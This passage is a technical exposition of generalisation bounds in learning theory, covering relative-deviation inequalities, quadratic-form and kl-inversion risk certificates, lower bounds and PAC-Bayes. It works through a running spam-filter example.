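The sum of squares, which is the variance of the random sum, is therefore at most T. The denominator of the relative deviation cancels this variance, so the probability is at most e^(−nε²/4) however many mistakes the filter makes.

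Suppose a filter makes 20 mistakes on the 20,000 real and ghost emails combined. At most 20 of the swaps can affect the difference between its two error rates, so the standard deviation of that difference is at most √20/10,000, or 0.00045. For a filter with 5,000 mistakes, the limit is 0.0071, about sixteen times as large. Dividing each limit by the square root of the filter's overall error rate, √(T/(2n)), gives 0.014 in both cases. The proof of the additive bound doesn't divide by this square root, so it has to allow for all 10,000 swaps affecting the difference.

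Filters that agree on all 2n examples have the same ratio after any set of swaps. For the union bound, we therefore only need to multiply e^(−nε²/4) by the number of labelings, S_H(2n), as in the additive proof. Averaging over the draw of the examples replaces S_H(2n) with E[S_H(2n)], and multiplying by the factor of 4 from the first step completes the proof.

The first step also explains why the theorem improves on the older additive bound even at R = 1. The additive proof requires only that the ghost error come within ε/2 of the true risk, which leaves half of the gap for the rest of the argument. Here the ghost error must reach R, which is less likely, so the leading factor is 4 instead of 2. But the whole gap remains, so the exponent is −nε²/4 instead of −nε²/8.

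### A lemma that nobody had proved

Many binomial distributions are nearly symmetric, so the variable reaches its mean with probability about 1/2, well above the 1/4 in the lemma. The symmetry breaks down when there are few trials or when the success probability p is close to 0 or 1. With 10,000 trials and p = 0.00001, the mean is 0.1, so the variable reaches it only if there is at least one success, which has a probability of 9.5%. With two trials and p slightly above 1/2, the mean is slightly above 1, so both trials must succeed. The probability of this is only just above 1/4, so the lemma could not hold with a larger constant.

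Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Tight Lower Bound on the Probability of a Binomial Exceeding its Expectation*, found that Vapnik had stated the lemma without proof and that Anthony and Shawe-Taylor had used it without proof or reference. Jaeger's 2005 attempt at a proof worked only when the number of trials, n, was large enough. Greenberg and Mohri proved the lemma for every n and every success probability p above 1/n. They showed that it was enough to consider values of p that are multiples of 1/n, then handled those using the Camp–Paulson approximation, a normal approximation that corrects for asymmetry.

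Rigollet and Tong had already proved part of the lemma in 2011. Doerr (2017) notes in *An Elementary Analysis of the Probability That a Binomial Random Variable Exceeds Its Expectation* that their proof covers all p from 1/n to 1/2. That range is enough to prove the theorem for the predictors in H with R ≤ 1/2, because they form a class that does not depend on the sample and one can apply the theorem to that class alone. The unproved case therefore concerned only predictors that are wrong more often than right.

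Pinelis (2021) gives a much shorter proof in *Best lower bound on the probability of a binomial exceeding its expectation*. Let m be the smallest whole number above the mean np, so that exceeding the mean requires at least m successes. Lowering p until the mean is m − 1 cannot increase the probability of at least m successes. By a known monotonicity result, reducing the number of trials from n to m while raising p to keep the mean at m − 1 cannot increase it either. All m trials must then succeed, and each does so with probability 1 − 1/m, so the probability is (1 − 1/m)^m, which is at least 1/4 for m ≥ 2.

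This argument shows that the variable strictly exceeds its mean with probability at least 1/4. Cortes and colleagues write their first step with the ghost error strictly above R, which is slightly more than Greenberg and Mohri's lemma provides. This does no harm, because the step also works when the ghost error equals R. Doerr and Pinelis also each prove the strict version for ln(4/3)/n ≤ p < 1, where the lower limit is about 0.29/n.

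The constant 1/4 is pessimistic for most predictors. Doerr's more detailed bound shows that with 10,000 examples and R = 0.01, the ghost error exceeds R with probability above 0.45, which would reduce the factor of 4 to a little over 2. Cortes and colleagues mention a smaller reduction, to 3.375, if one assumes nε² > 2 instead of nε² > 1. Neither reduction changes the final bound much, because the factor is inside a logarithm. Even a factor of exactly 2 would only lower 0.0756√R to 0.0737√R for the threshold class.

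Bartlett and Lugosi avoided the lemma in 1998. They subtract a slack γ from the gap before dividing by √R, so the ghost error only has to be within γ/2 of the true risk. The Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which uses only the variance, shows that this happens with probability at least one half if n ≥ 1/γ². The proof is complete, and its leading factor is only 2. But with 10,000 examples the slack must be at least 0.01, which removes most of the benefit for a filter whose true risk is 0.001. They remark that a weaker condition suffices for predictors whose losses have low variance.

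### Predictors with zero risk

The theorem divides by √R, so the ratio is 0/0 for a predictor that never errs. The ratio that compares the two samples is also 0/0 if a predictor makes no mistakes on either. According to Cortes and colleagues, earlier authors had not treated this problem rigorously.

Their repair is to add a constant τ > 0 to R under the root, and 1/n to the sum of the two sample errors. The 1/n costs nothing, because the first step of the proof already has room for it. For τ, they prove that the bound

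P(some h in H has R(h) − R̂(h) > ε√(R(h) + τ)) ≤ 4 E[S_H(2n)] e^(−nε²/4)

holds for every τ > 0. The right-hand side does not contain τ, so one can let τ shrink to zero. If a predictor satisfies R − R̂ > ε√R, it also satisfies the version with τ once τ is small enough, so the same limit applies to the probability that some predictor has R − R̂ > ε√R. This last statement involves no division and makes sense at R = 0, where R̂ is 0 as well (with probability 1) and there is no gap to limit. The defect was therefore in the way the theorem was written, and no numerical bound changes.

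### When training error exceeds true risk

The theorem also has a counterpart for training errors that are too high:

P(sup (R̂(h) − R(h))/√R̂(h) > ε) ≤ 4 E[S_H(2n)] e^(−nε²/4)

Here the denominator is √R̂, with the ratio taken as zero when R̂ = 0. The same bound with √R would be false, even for a single predictor. For example, a filter with R = 10^(−8) has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 of making at least one mistake on a sample of 10,000 emails, in which case R̂ is at least 10^(−4). Dividing R̂ − R by √R = 10^(−4) then gives a ratio of at least 0.9999. At ε = 0.9, the bound would limit the probability of such a large ratio to 4e^(−2025), far below 1 in 10,000. Dividing by √R̂ instead gives a ratio of about 0.01 for a single mistake, and at ε = 0.01 the bound is above 1, so there is no contradiction.

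Proving the reverse direction takes more than exchanging R and R̂. The ghost error must now be at or below R, which requires the mirror image of the binomial lemma, namely that a binomial variable is at or below its mean with probability above 1/4 if p < 1 − 1/n. Greenberg and Mohri derive this from their main result by counting failures instead of successes. In the original direction, a large gap forces R above 1/n, but now R must be below 1 − 1/n, which takes a different argument. If R̂ − R > ε√R̂, then √R̂ > ε, and since R̂ is at most 1, R must be below 1 − ε², which is less than 1 − 1/n. The swaps, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then proceed as before. Cortes and colleagues could find no full proof of this direction in earlier work, although Anthony and Bartlett had stated two-sided versions in 1999.

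A risk certificate is an upper limit on R, so it needs only the original direction. The reverse direction matters when comparing the selected predictor with the best one in the class, because the best one may have a high training error by chance. Only that predictor's training error needs to be bounded, which Bartlett and Lugosi do with a version of Bernstein's inequality. They show that the number of examples needed to come within ε of the lowest risk in the class, R*, grows as the larger of R*/ε² and 1/ε, leaving aside its dependence on the complexity of the class and the confidence level. If R* and ε are both 0.01, both terms are 100, whereas the additive bound's 1/ε² is 10,000.

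## Solving the quadratic: the certificate for small training error

The relative-deviation bound limits the gap between true and empirical risk, but the limit contains the unknown true risk. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √(2K R(h)) for every h in H

For a given training error, only some values of R satisfy this inequality, and the largest of them is an upper limit on the true risk. To find it, write x = √R, which turns the inequality into

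x² − √(2K) x − R̂ ≤ 0

The left-hand side is zero or negative only between its two roots, so x is at most the larger root:

√R ≤ √(K/2) + √(R̂ + K/2)

Squaring both sides gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + K + √(K² + 2K R̂(h)) for every h in H

This certificate, called the *quadratic form*, is equivalent to the inequality it came from, because every step also works in reverse. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, also write it as the square (√(R̂ + K/2) + √(K/2))² and use it for randomised predictors, with a different complexity term in place of K.

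For the 20-rule spam filter, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, K is 0.001686 and the two certificates compare as follows.

| Training error R̂ | Additive form | Quadratic form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0290 | 0.0034 |
| 0.01 | 0.0390 | 0.0177 |
| 0.1 | 0.1290 | 0.1201 |
| 0.3 | 0.3290 | 0.3335 |

The quadratic form lowers the limit for a filter with no training mistakes from 290 errors per 10,000 emails to 34. At a training error of 1%, it reduces the margin from 0.0290 to 0.0077. At 30%, it is slightly worse.

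### Vapnik's notation

Vapnik writes the certificate as

R ≤ R̂ + (ε/2)(1 + √(1 + 4R̂/ε))

Here ε is a complexity term, not a gap. Setting ε = 2K turns the second part into K(1 + √(1 + 2R̂/K)) = K + √(K² + 2KR̂), so the two versions are the same.

For an infinite class, one also needs the right value of ε, and it is easy to be wrong by a factor of two. Catoni, in *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds*, restates the theorem from Vapnik's 1998 book as

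R ≤ R̂ + (2D/n)(1 + √(1 + nR̂/D)), where D = ln E[S_H(2n)] + ln(4/δ)

Matching the terms gives ε = 4D/n, so K = 2D/n. The relative-deviation theorem leads to the same K, because its limit on the gap, 2√(RD/n), equals √(2KR). *A complexity analysis of statistical learning algorithms* (2012) quotes Vapnik's ε in terms of the VC dimension d, with a confidence parameter twice Vapnik's. In Vapnik's parameter, ε is 4(d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n, which is what Sauer's lemma gives for 4D/n.

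An earlier paper by Vapnik, *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, is less reliable on this point. He writes ln(1/δ) where the later theorem has ln(4/δ). He also states that the margin at zero training error is twice the square of the additive margin, but his own formula gives four times the square.

### From 1/n to 1/√n

When R̂ = 0, the quadratic form equals 2K. For a finite class, K is a fixed number divided by n, so doubling the number of examples halves this certificate. If a 20-rule filter makes no training mistakes, certifying an error rate of 1% takes 3,372 emails with the quadratic form and 84,294 with the additive form.

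When R̂ is well above K, the term 2KR̂ dominates under the root, so the margin is close to √(2KR̂) and shrinks only as 1/√n. The two terms under the root are equal at R̂ = K/2, which is about 8 mistakes for 10,000 emails. The next table gives the margins for the same filter class at different sample sizes.

| Emails n | Additive | Quadratic, R̂ = 0.01 | Quadratic, R̂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0918 | 0.0418 | 0.0337 |
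| 10,000 | 0.0290 | 0.0077 | 0.0034 |
| 100,000 | 0.0092 | 0.0020 | 0.00034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0029 | 0.00060 | 0.000034 |

In the last column, the margin becomes ten times smaller whenever the number of emails grows tenfold. With a training error of 1%, the first tenfold increase reduces the margin by a factor of 5.4 and the last by only 3.4, close to √10. From then on, the quadratic form's margin stays at about 2√R̂ times the additive one, or roughly a fifth at R̂ = 0.01.

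Even at zero training error, the bound of 2K is about twice as large as necessary for a finite class. A predictor with risk R makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − R)^n, which is at most e^(−nR). The union bound then gives R ≤ K, which is 0.0017 for the filter. Exact inversion of the binary relative entropy also removes the extra factor of two.

### Two simpler versions

Since √(a + b) is at most √a + √b, the quadratic form implies

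R ≤ R̂ + 2K + √(2KR̂)

Cortes and colleagues state their certificate for infinite classes in this version, which agrees with the quadratic form at R̂ = 0 and is never more than K higher. At a training error of 1%, using this version instead of the quadratic form raises the spam filter's limit from 0.0177 to 0.0192.

García-Pérez and colleagues trace the PAC-Bayes counterpart back to Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013). They note that later authors have called it "better" and "more refined" than the additive form, but object that this depends strongly on R̂ and K. For the 20-rule filter, it is lower than the additive form only when the training error is below 0.195.

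The other version replaces the square root with a multiple of the training error. For any v > 0,

R ≤ (1 + v)R̂ + K(1 + v)²/(2v)

This bound follows from applying the inequality √(2KR) ≤ cR + K/(2c), which holds for every c > 0, to the original limit on the gap, then setting c = v/(1 + v) and solving for R. With v = 1, it takes the easily remembered form R ≤ 2R̂ + 2K. For the filter with a 1% training error, this limits the true risk to at most 0.0234.

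The quadratic form is a concave function of R̂, and for v up to 1 each of these limits is a straight line touching its curve from above. With v = 0.28, the line touches the curve almost exactly at R̂ = 0.01 and gives the same limit, 0.0177. One can choose v after seeing the data without any correction, because all the lines follow from the same inequality.

Cortes and colleagues prove a similar bound for infinite classes, with 2K(1 + v)/v as the second term. For small v, this is nearly four times the term above. They call the result "remarkable" because the second term shrinks as 1/n whatever the training error. But the bound also multiplies the training error by 1 + v. If R̂ stays at 10% and v is fixed at 0.1, the certificate never falls below 11%, however many examples are collected.

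### Where the additive form is lower

In the first table, the additive form is lower at a training error of 30%. Let U be the value of the quadratic form. It is the largest R that satisfies the original inequality, so it satisfies it with equality:

U − R̂ = √(2KU)

The additive margin is √(K/2), so the quadratic margin is smaller exactly when 2KU < K/2, that is, when U < 1/4. At U = 1/4, both margins are √(K/2), so the crossover is at a training error of 1/4 − √(K/2), which is 0.221 for the 20-rule filter.

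García-Pérez and colleagues also give 1/4 as the crossover, but they apply the condition to the true risk, when it should apply to the certified value. If a 20-rule filter's true risk and training error are both 24%, the quadratic form gives 0.2702 and the additive form 0.2690, so the additive form is lower even though the true risk is below 1/4.

When there are so few examples that K is above 1/8, or equivalently √(K/2) is above 1/4, the additive form is lower at every training error. For the 20-rule filter, this means fewer than 135 emails. Both certificates are then above 1/4 even if the filter makes no mistakes on those emails.

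One can report the lower of the two certificates after giving each of them half of δ, which raises K by about 4% here.

### A class with VC dimension 20

For a class known only to have VC dimension 20, Sauer's lemma shows that ln S(2n) is at most 158.2 at n = 10,000. With δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) adds 4.4, so D = 162.5 and K = 2D/n = 0.0325. At zero training error, the quadratic form then gives an upper limit of 0.065 on the true risk.

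The additive certificate gave 0.36 for the same class, using the margin √(8D/n), as in *A second look at the theory of generalization*. Much of the difference comes from the exponent −nε²/8 that produces this margin, and only part from the quadratic form. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization* has an additive bound with the exponent −nε² and a relative bound with −nε²/4. If both bounds use the same D, the additive margin is √(D/n), or 0.127.

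| Training error R̂ | Quadratic form | Additive, exponent −nε² | Additive, exponent −nε²/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.137 | 0.371 |
| 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.227 | 0.461 |
| 0.3 | 0.476 | 0.427 | 0.661 |

If the additive bound has the exponent −anε² and the relative bound has −bnε², with the same logarithmic term, the certificates are equal when the certified value is b/a. This value is 1/4 both for a finite class, where a = 2 and b = 1/2, and for Vapnik's pair, where a = 1 and b = 1/4. With a = 1/8 and b = 1/4, the crossover would be at 2, so the quadratic form is lower whenever either certificate is below 1, the trivial limit on risk.

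Published constants vary even more than this. *Complexity Regularization and Local Metric Entropy* (2016) derives an additive certificate with 32 in place of 8 and a slightly different logarithmic term. Its margin for the same class is 0.78. The difference between a quadratic certificate from one textbook and an additive one from another may therefore come mostly from the constants in their proofs.

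The constants in the quadratic form can also be improved. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) works through a harder case, with 1,000 examples, VC dimension 10, δ = 0.01 and a training error of 20%. Vapnik's certificate is 0.610, which is worse than random guessing. The best new bound gives 0.4211. Part of the improvement comes from using a ghost sample 15 times as large as the real one, and part from avoiding a normal approximation. The case is also well above the crossover, and an additive bound with the exponent −nε² would already give 0.463.

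### Lower bounds

Better constants do not change the form of the certificate, which has one term of order K and another of order √(KR̂). The second term is unavoidable even for a single predictor chosen before the data. In nearly 6% of samples of 10,000 emails, a filter with a true risk of 1% misclassifies at most 84. At δ = 0.05, any certificate that increases with the training error must therefore give at least 1% when R̂ = 0.84%. The quadratic form with |H| = 1 gives 1.10%.

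For a whole class, most known lower bounds are about learning. They limit how close any algorithm can come to R*, the lowest true risk in the class. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, quote one for classes of VC dimension d. Whatever the algorithm, there are a class and a distribution for which, with probability at least δ, the selected predictor's true risk is at least

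R* + c(√(R*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n)

where c > 0 is a universal constant. These are the two terms of the quadratic form, apart from constants and a logarithm. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, describe the same transition from d/n at zero error to √(R*d/n), and credit it to Devroye and Lugosi. In sample sizes, d + ln(1/δ) multiplies the 1/ε needed at R* = 0 and the 1/ε² needed in general. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) extends the second result to classes whose members may be undefined on some inputs.

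The logarithm comes from Sauer's lemma, which makes D grow as d ln(2en/d) instead of d. At n = 10,000 and d = 20, the logarithm multiplies d by 7.9. At zero training error, a uniform certificate cannot avoid this factor in general. Hanneke and colleagues cite a lower bound of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n for every *proper* learner, meaning one that must return a member of the class. If R* = 0, a learner that minimises training error returns a predictor with R̂ = 0, so a certificate of a smaller order at R̂ = 0 would contradict the lower bound.

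At larger errors one can do better. *Chaining* groups similar predictors together and bounds the differences between neighbours, instead of treating every labeling separately. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits Talagrand's chaining bounds with removing the logarithm when R* may take any value. Hanneke and colleagues state a uniform bound that covers the cases in between:

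|R − R̂| ≤ C(√(R(d ln(1/R) + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n)

The term ln(1/R) has replaced ln(n/d) under the root, and it is only 2.3 at R = 0.1. However, the bound does not specify the constant C, so one cannot compute a certificate from it as it stands.

### Why minimising training error costs a logarithm

Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no proper learner can avoid the remaining factor √ln(1/R*), except when R* is very small or large. In a spam-filtering version of their construction, every email is legitimate, there are 2,000 senders, and each filter in the class must flag exactly 20 of them. Every flagged email is then an error, so the best filter flags the 20 senders who write least.

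Suppose that in a sample of a million emails, 20 rare senders have an expected count of 475 each and the others about 500. Each count has a standard deviation of about 22. About 20 of the many ordinary senders will have counts below 448 by chance, but only about two of the rare senders will. A filter that flagged nobody would make no mistakes, but the class does not contain one. The filter with the lowest training error flags the 20 lowest counts, so most of the senders it flags are ordinary. The lowest of many random counts fall more than one standard deviation below their mean, and this excess produces the logarithm.

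An *improper* learner may return a classifier outside the class. Hanneke and colleagues propose one that looks for two nearly optimal filters that disagree on many emails. Exactly one of them is wrong on each email where they disagree, so they must make fewer mistakes where they agree. The algorithm repeats the search on the emails where all earlier pairs agree, until the error there is low enough or the remaining good filters are nearly identical. It then trains one filter for those emails and another for the rest. The rest make up at most a small multiple of R*, so a cruder filter is good enough for them.

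This was the first algorithm to provably outperform training-error minimisation when R* is not zero. It removes the logarithm from the square-root term but makes the other term of order ln⁵(n/d)(d + ln(1/δ))/n. With 10,000 examples and d = 20, that second term is about 21 even if the hidden constant is 1, so the guarantee is useful only for much larger samples.

*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) removes the extra logarithms with a learner that matches the lower bound at every R*, up to a constant factor. The theorem's constant is 2 × 10⁸, and ln(48/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). For d = 20, δ = 0.05 and R* = 0, the guarantee drops below 1 only after about 5.4 billion examples. The guarantee also bounds the distance from R*, which is unknown, so it doesn't give a computable certificate. The learner is generally improper, meaning it can return a classifier outside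 the class, so a uniform certificate for the class may not cover that classifier. Certifying it would take a separate argument or a fresh set of examples.

Massart and Nédélec show that limits on label noise can bring the rate close to 1/n even when R* is far from zero. Suppose each email is spam with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, and the class contains the best possible filter. Then R* = 1/4, but the true risk of the filter with the smallest training error still approaches R* at a rate of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. They prove that this factor is necessary for half-spaces in two or more dimensions. For some other VC classes, it is unnecessary.

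A certificate for R does not become tighter in the same way. Two similar filters make most of their mistakes on the same emails, so the difference between their training errors varies little from sample to sample, which makes it easy to find a filter close to the best. But the training error of either filter has a standard deviation of √(R(1 − R)/n), or 0.0043 for R = 1/4 and 10,000 emails, and any certificate based on that training error has to allow for this variation.

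## Exact inversion and the formulas that approximate it

The additive and quadratic certificates both start from an inequality that replaces the distribution of the training error with something easier to handle. For 0-1 loss this step is unnecessary, because the number of mistakes on the n examples follows a binomial distribution if the predictor was chosen without looking at them, and a computer can invert that distribution directly.

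### The binomial tail and the held-out certificate

Suppose the spam team sets m emails aside, trains its filter on the rest and then counts k mistakes on the m held-out emails. As far as those emails are concerned, the filter was fixed in advance, so the certificate needs no union bound. The probability of k or fewer mistakes is

Σ C(m,i) Rⁱ (1 − R)^(m−i), summed over i = 0, …, k

This probability falls as R rises, and the certificate is the largest R for which the probability is still at least δ. The certificate is false only if the count is in the lowest part of its distribution, which has probability at most δ. Statisticians call the certificate the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit (1934). Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls it the test set bound and argues that it should replace the usual ways of reporting a classifier's error.

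When there are no training mistakes, the sum is just (1 − R)^m. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.0030. The additive form for a single predictor gives 0.0387. The simpler zero-error limit K, here ln(1/δ)/m, agrees with the exact limit to four decimal places.

Langford's example is a weather forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. With a total failure probability of 0.1 across both bounds, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error between 0.26 and 0.50. The exact binomial calculation narrows the range to 0.30–0.47.

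He is more worried about a third method, which treats the error count as normally distributed and reports the mean plus or minus two estimated standard deviations. On standard test problems, this produced intervals that extended below 0 or above 1. When a classifier makes no mistakes, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval shrinks to the point 0 however few examples there were.

The binomial limit has almost no slack, but the held-out emails cannot help to train the filter. Langford points out that for some learning problems, training on the withheld examples would have reduced the true error from 0.5 to 0. To use all the data for both training and bounding the error, one can combine the binomial tail with the union bound by inverting the tail at δ/|H| instead of δ. For the 20-rule filter with 100 mistakes on 10,000 training emails, this gives an upper limit of 0.0164. A held-out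 set of 1,000 emails with 10 mistakes gives nearly the same limit, 0.0169. So for this class, the freedom to search a million settings makes 10,000 training emails about as informative about the true error as 1,000 held-out emails.

Langford also proves that the combined bound cannot be much tighter without further information. For any sample size, number of mistakes and δ, he constructs a problem with independent errors in which the certificate fails with probability at least δ − δ², which is 0.0475 at δ = 0.05.

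### The binary relative entropy

The binomial tail has a simple upper limit that loses little. For two error rates r and R, the *binary relative entropy* is

kl(r‖R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R))

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. It is zero when r = R and grows as they move apart. The Chernoff bound in its kl form is

P(R̂ ≤ r) ≤ e^(−n kl(r‖R)) for r < R

The proof is the same as for Hoeffding's inequality, except that it does not approximate the n factors. For 0-1 loss, the mean of e^(−λℓ) is exactly 1 − R + Re^(−λ), and choosing the best λ gives kl. Because the exponential function is convex, the mean is at most this value for other losses between 0 and 1, so the bound still holds.

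If a filter has a true risk of 3%, the kl form limits the probability of a training error of 1% or less on 10,000 emails to about 10^(−40). The exact probability is about 10^(−41), so the kl form is much closer than the earlier Chernoff bound, which gives about 10^(−29). When r = 0, the kl form equals (1 − R)^n, which is the exact probability of no training errors.

Setting the bound equal to δ/|H| and applying the union bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

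kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ K for every h in H with R(h) > R̂(h)

where K = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n as before. The certificate is the largest R that satisfies this inequality. No formula gives that R, but bisection finds it quickly, because kl(R̂‖R) only increases as R moves up from R̂.

For the 20-rule filter, K is 0.001686. If its training error is 1%, the limit lies between 0.01 and the additive limit of 0.0390. The midpoint, 0.0245, has a kl of 0.0056, which is larger than K, so the limit must be lower. The next midpoint, 0.01725, has a kl of 0.0018, which is still slightly too large. The third, 0.0136, has a kl of 0.0005, so the limit is higher. Fifteen halvings locate the limit to within one in a million, at 0.0169, compared with 0.0177 from the quadratic form.

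Catoni (2006), in *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning*, derives the same certificate for a single predictor in a different way. He finds an upper limit on R for each λ > 0 and takes the lowest. With 1,000 examples, 200 mistakes and δ = 0.01, the best λ is 234 and the limit is 0.2402. The additive and quadratic forms both give 0.248, and the binomial tail gives 0.231. Earlier versions of his work used a Bernstein-type approximation, but he found that keeping the exact expression made the results simpler and tighter.

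Taking the lowest limit is valid because the best λ for the underlying inequality depends only on n, δ and R. For a fixed predictor, R is an unknown constant, so the best λ is also constant, and taking the lowest limit does not make the mistake of choosing λ after seeing the data. In a finite class, the union bound lets each predictor have its own λ.

### Two relaxations of one bound

The additive and quadratic forms both follow from the kl inequality. As R increases, the slope of kl(R̂‖R) at a point x is (x − R̂)/(x(1 − x)), so

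kl(R̂‖R) = ∫ (x − R̂)/(x(1 − x)) dx, from x = R̂ to x = R

Replacing the denominator with something larger makes the integral smaller, and if the result is simple enough, one can solve for R. The product x(1 − x) is never above 1/4. Using 1/4 gives *Pinsker's inequality*,

kl(R̂‖R) ≥ 2(R − R̂)²

Combined with kl ≤ K, this yields R ≤ R̂ + √(K/2), the additive form. The product is also at most x, which is at most R. Using R gives the *refined Pinsker inequality*,

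kl(R̂‖R) ≥ (R − R̂)²/(2R)

This yields R − R̂ ≤ √(2KR), and solving for R gives the quadratic form. The two certificates therefore differ only in how they approximate the variance x(1 − x). The additive form replaces the variance with its maximum, and the quadratic form uses an upper bound that is accurate when R is small.

Both forms are relaxations of the same inequality, so kl inversion never gives a looser bound than either. A team that uses it doesn't need to choose between the two forms or split δ between them.

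### PAC-Bayes: certifying a randomised predictor

The kl inequality above covers a finite class. The *PAC-Bayes* approach, which McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extends it to infinite classes by certifying a distribution over predictors instead of a single one. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

Before seeing the data, the team chooses a distribution P, the *prior*, over the class. After seeing the data, it chooses a second distribution Q, the *posterior*. The *randomised predictor* labels each new email using a fresh h drawn from Q. Its true risk R(Q) and empirical risk R̂(Q) are the averages of R(h) and R̂(h) over Q.

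The terms come from Bayesian statistics, but the prior need not express a belief, and Q need not come from Bayes' rule. Seldin stresses that the guarantee's probability is over draws of the sample, as usual, and that the guarantee holds for every Q at once.

The complexity of Q is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior,

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q

The theorem, due to Langford and Seeger with a later improvement by Maurer, is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

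kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ K for every Q, where K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n

In a PAC-Bayes bound, the divergence KL(Q‖P) replaces ln|H|. If the prior P is uniform over a finite class H, the divergence equals ln|H| when Q puts all its weight on one predictor, and falls to ln(|H|/M) when Q is uniform over M predictors. Seldin compares a VC bound to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance for everything on offer, and a PAC-Bayes bound to a restaurant where they pay on leaving for what they took.

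Suppose 1,024 of the million filter settings each misclassify exactly 100 training emails. If the team picks one of them, the PAC-Bayes limit is 0.0181, which is worse than the union bound's 0.0169 because of the extra term ln(2√n). If the team draws at random from all 1,024, the PAC-Bayes limit falls to 0.0165. At n = 10,000, 2√n is 200, so the two methods give the same limit when Q is spread evenly over 200 of these settings.

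For predictors with continuous parameters, ln|H| is infinite but the divergence can be small. Langford considers linear classifiers with a standard normal prior on each weight. Moving the centre of this distribution by a distance μ gives a divergence of μ²/2, however many weights there are. A shift of 5 gives a divergence of 12.5, which is about the value of ln|H| for a finite list of 270,000 predictors.

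The certificate applies to the randomised predictor, and a single h drawn from Q may have higher risk. A common alternative is a majority vote weighted by Q. The vote errs only when at least half of Q by weight errs, so by Markov's inequality its risk is at most 2R(Q).

### Why the prior may not use the certifying data

The proof replaces the union bound with a *change of measure*. For any function f of the predictor and any distributions Q and P,

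average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^f under P)

Now let f(h) = n kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). Since kl is convex, the left-hand side is at least n kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)). On the right, only the average under P is random, and it does not depend on Q. For each fixed h, the mean of e^f over samples is at most 2√n. If P is also fixed, the mean of the average under P is at most 2√n too, so by Markov's inequality this average exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise, the theorem holds for all Q simultaneously.

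If P depended on the sample, it could put its weight on the predictors whose training errors were misleadingly low on that sample, and 2√n would no longer bound the mean of the average. A team that set P equal to Q after training would report a divergence of zero whatever its filter's true risk. This is the same mistake as declaring a class of one predictor after training.

The prior may use other data. The team can fit it to half of the emails, as long as the certificate uses only R̂ and n from the other half. There are also theorems for priors that do use the certifying data, at a price. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) considers a Gibbs prior, which weights each predictor by e^(−γR̂), so a larger γ makes it follow the data more closely. One of its bounds adds

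2γ²/n + γ√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)

to the numerator of K and doubles the 2√n inside the logarithm. With γ = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator grows by about 5.7 in all. That is worthwhile if the better prior reduces the divergence by more.

### The extra logarithm

The term ln(2√n), which is absent from the kl certificate for a finite class, comes from bounding the mean of e^(n kl(R̂‖R)). The probability of exactly k mistakes is at most e^(−n kl(k/n‖R)), so each of the n + 1 possible counts contributes at most 1 to the mean, which is therefore at most n + 1. Langford's tutorial uses this bound. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2013, first posted in 2004), Maurer lowers it to 2√n with Stirling's approximation of the factorial. He also shows that for 0-1 loss the mean is at least √n, so this method of proof cannot remove the term.

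Earlier versions had a larger extra term. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) quotes McAllester's theorem for general classes, in which this term is 2.5 ln n + 8 and the denominator under the square root is 2n − 1. At n = 10,000, the extra term is 31.0 in McAllester's version, 9.2 in Langford's and 5.3 in Maurer's. Maurer calls his improvement "not spectacular", but notes that at this sample size, a limit that used to hold with failure probability 1/100 now holds with failure probability below 1/10,000.

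For a single predictor, the best λ was a constant. In PAC-Bayes, it depends on R(Q), which changes with the sample because Q does. Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound avoids the extra logarithm but requires choosing λ before seeing the sample, and choosing it from a grid adds back a smaller penalty. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) studies the proof with an arbitrary convex function in place of kl, and shows that no such function can give a lower limit than kl inversion with ln(1/δ) alone. It leaves open whether a bound can always reach that limit, a problem Langford posed in 2002. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) proves a bound tighter than Maurer's by another method. Maurer's remains the usual starting point, for example in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026).

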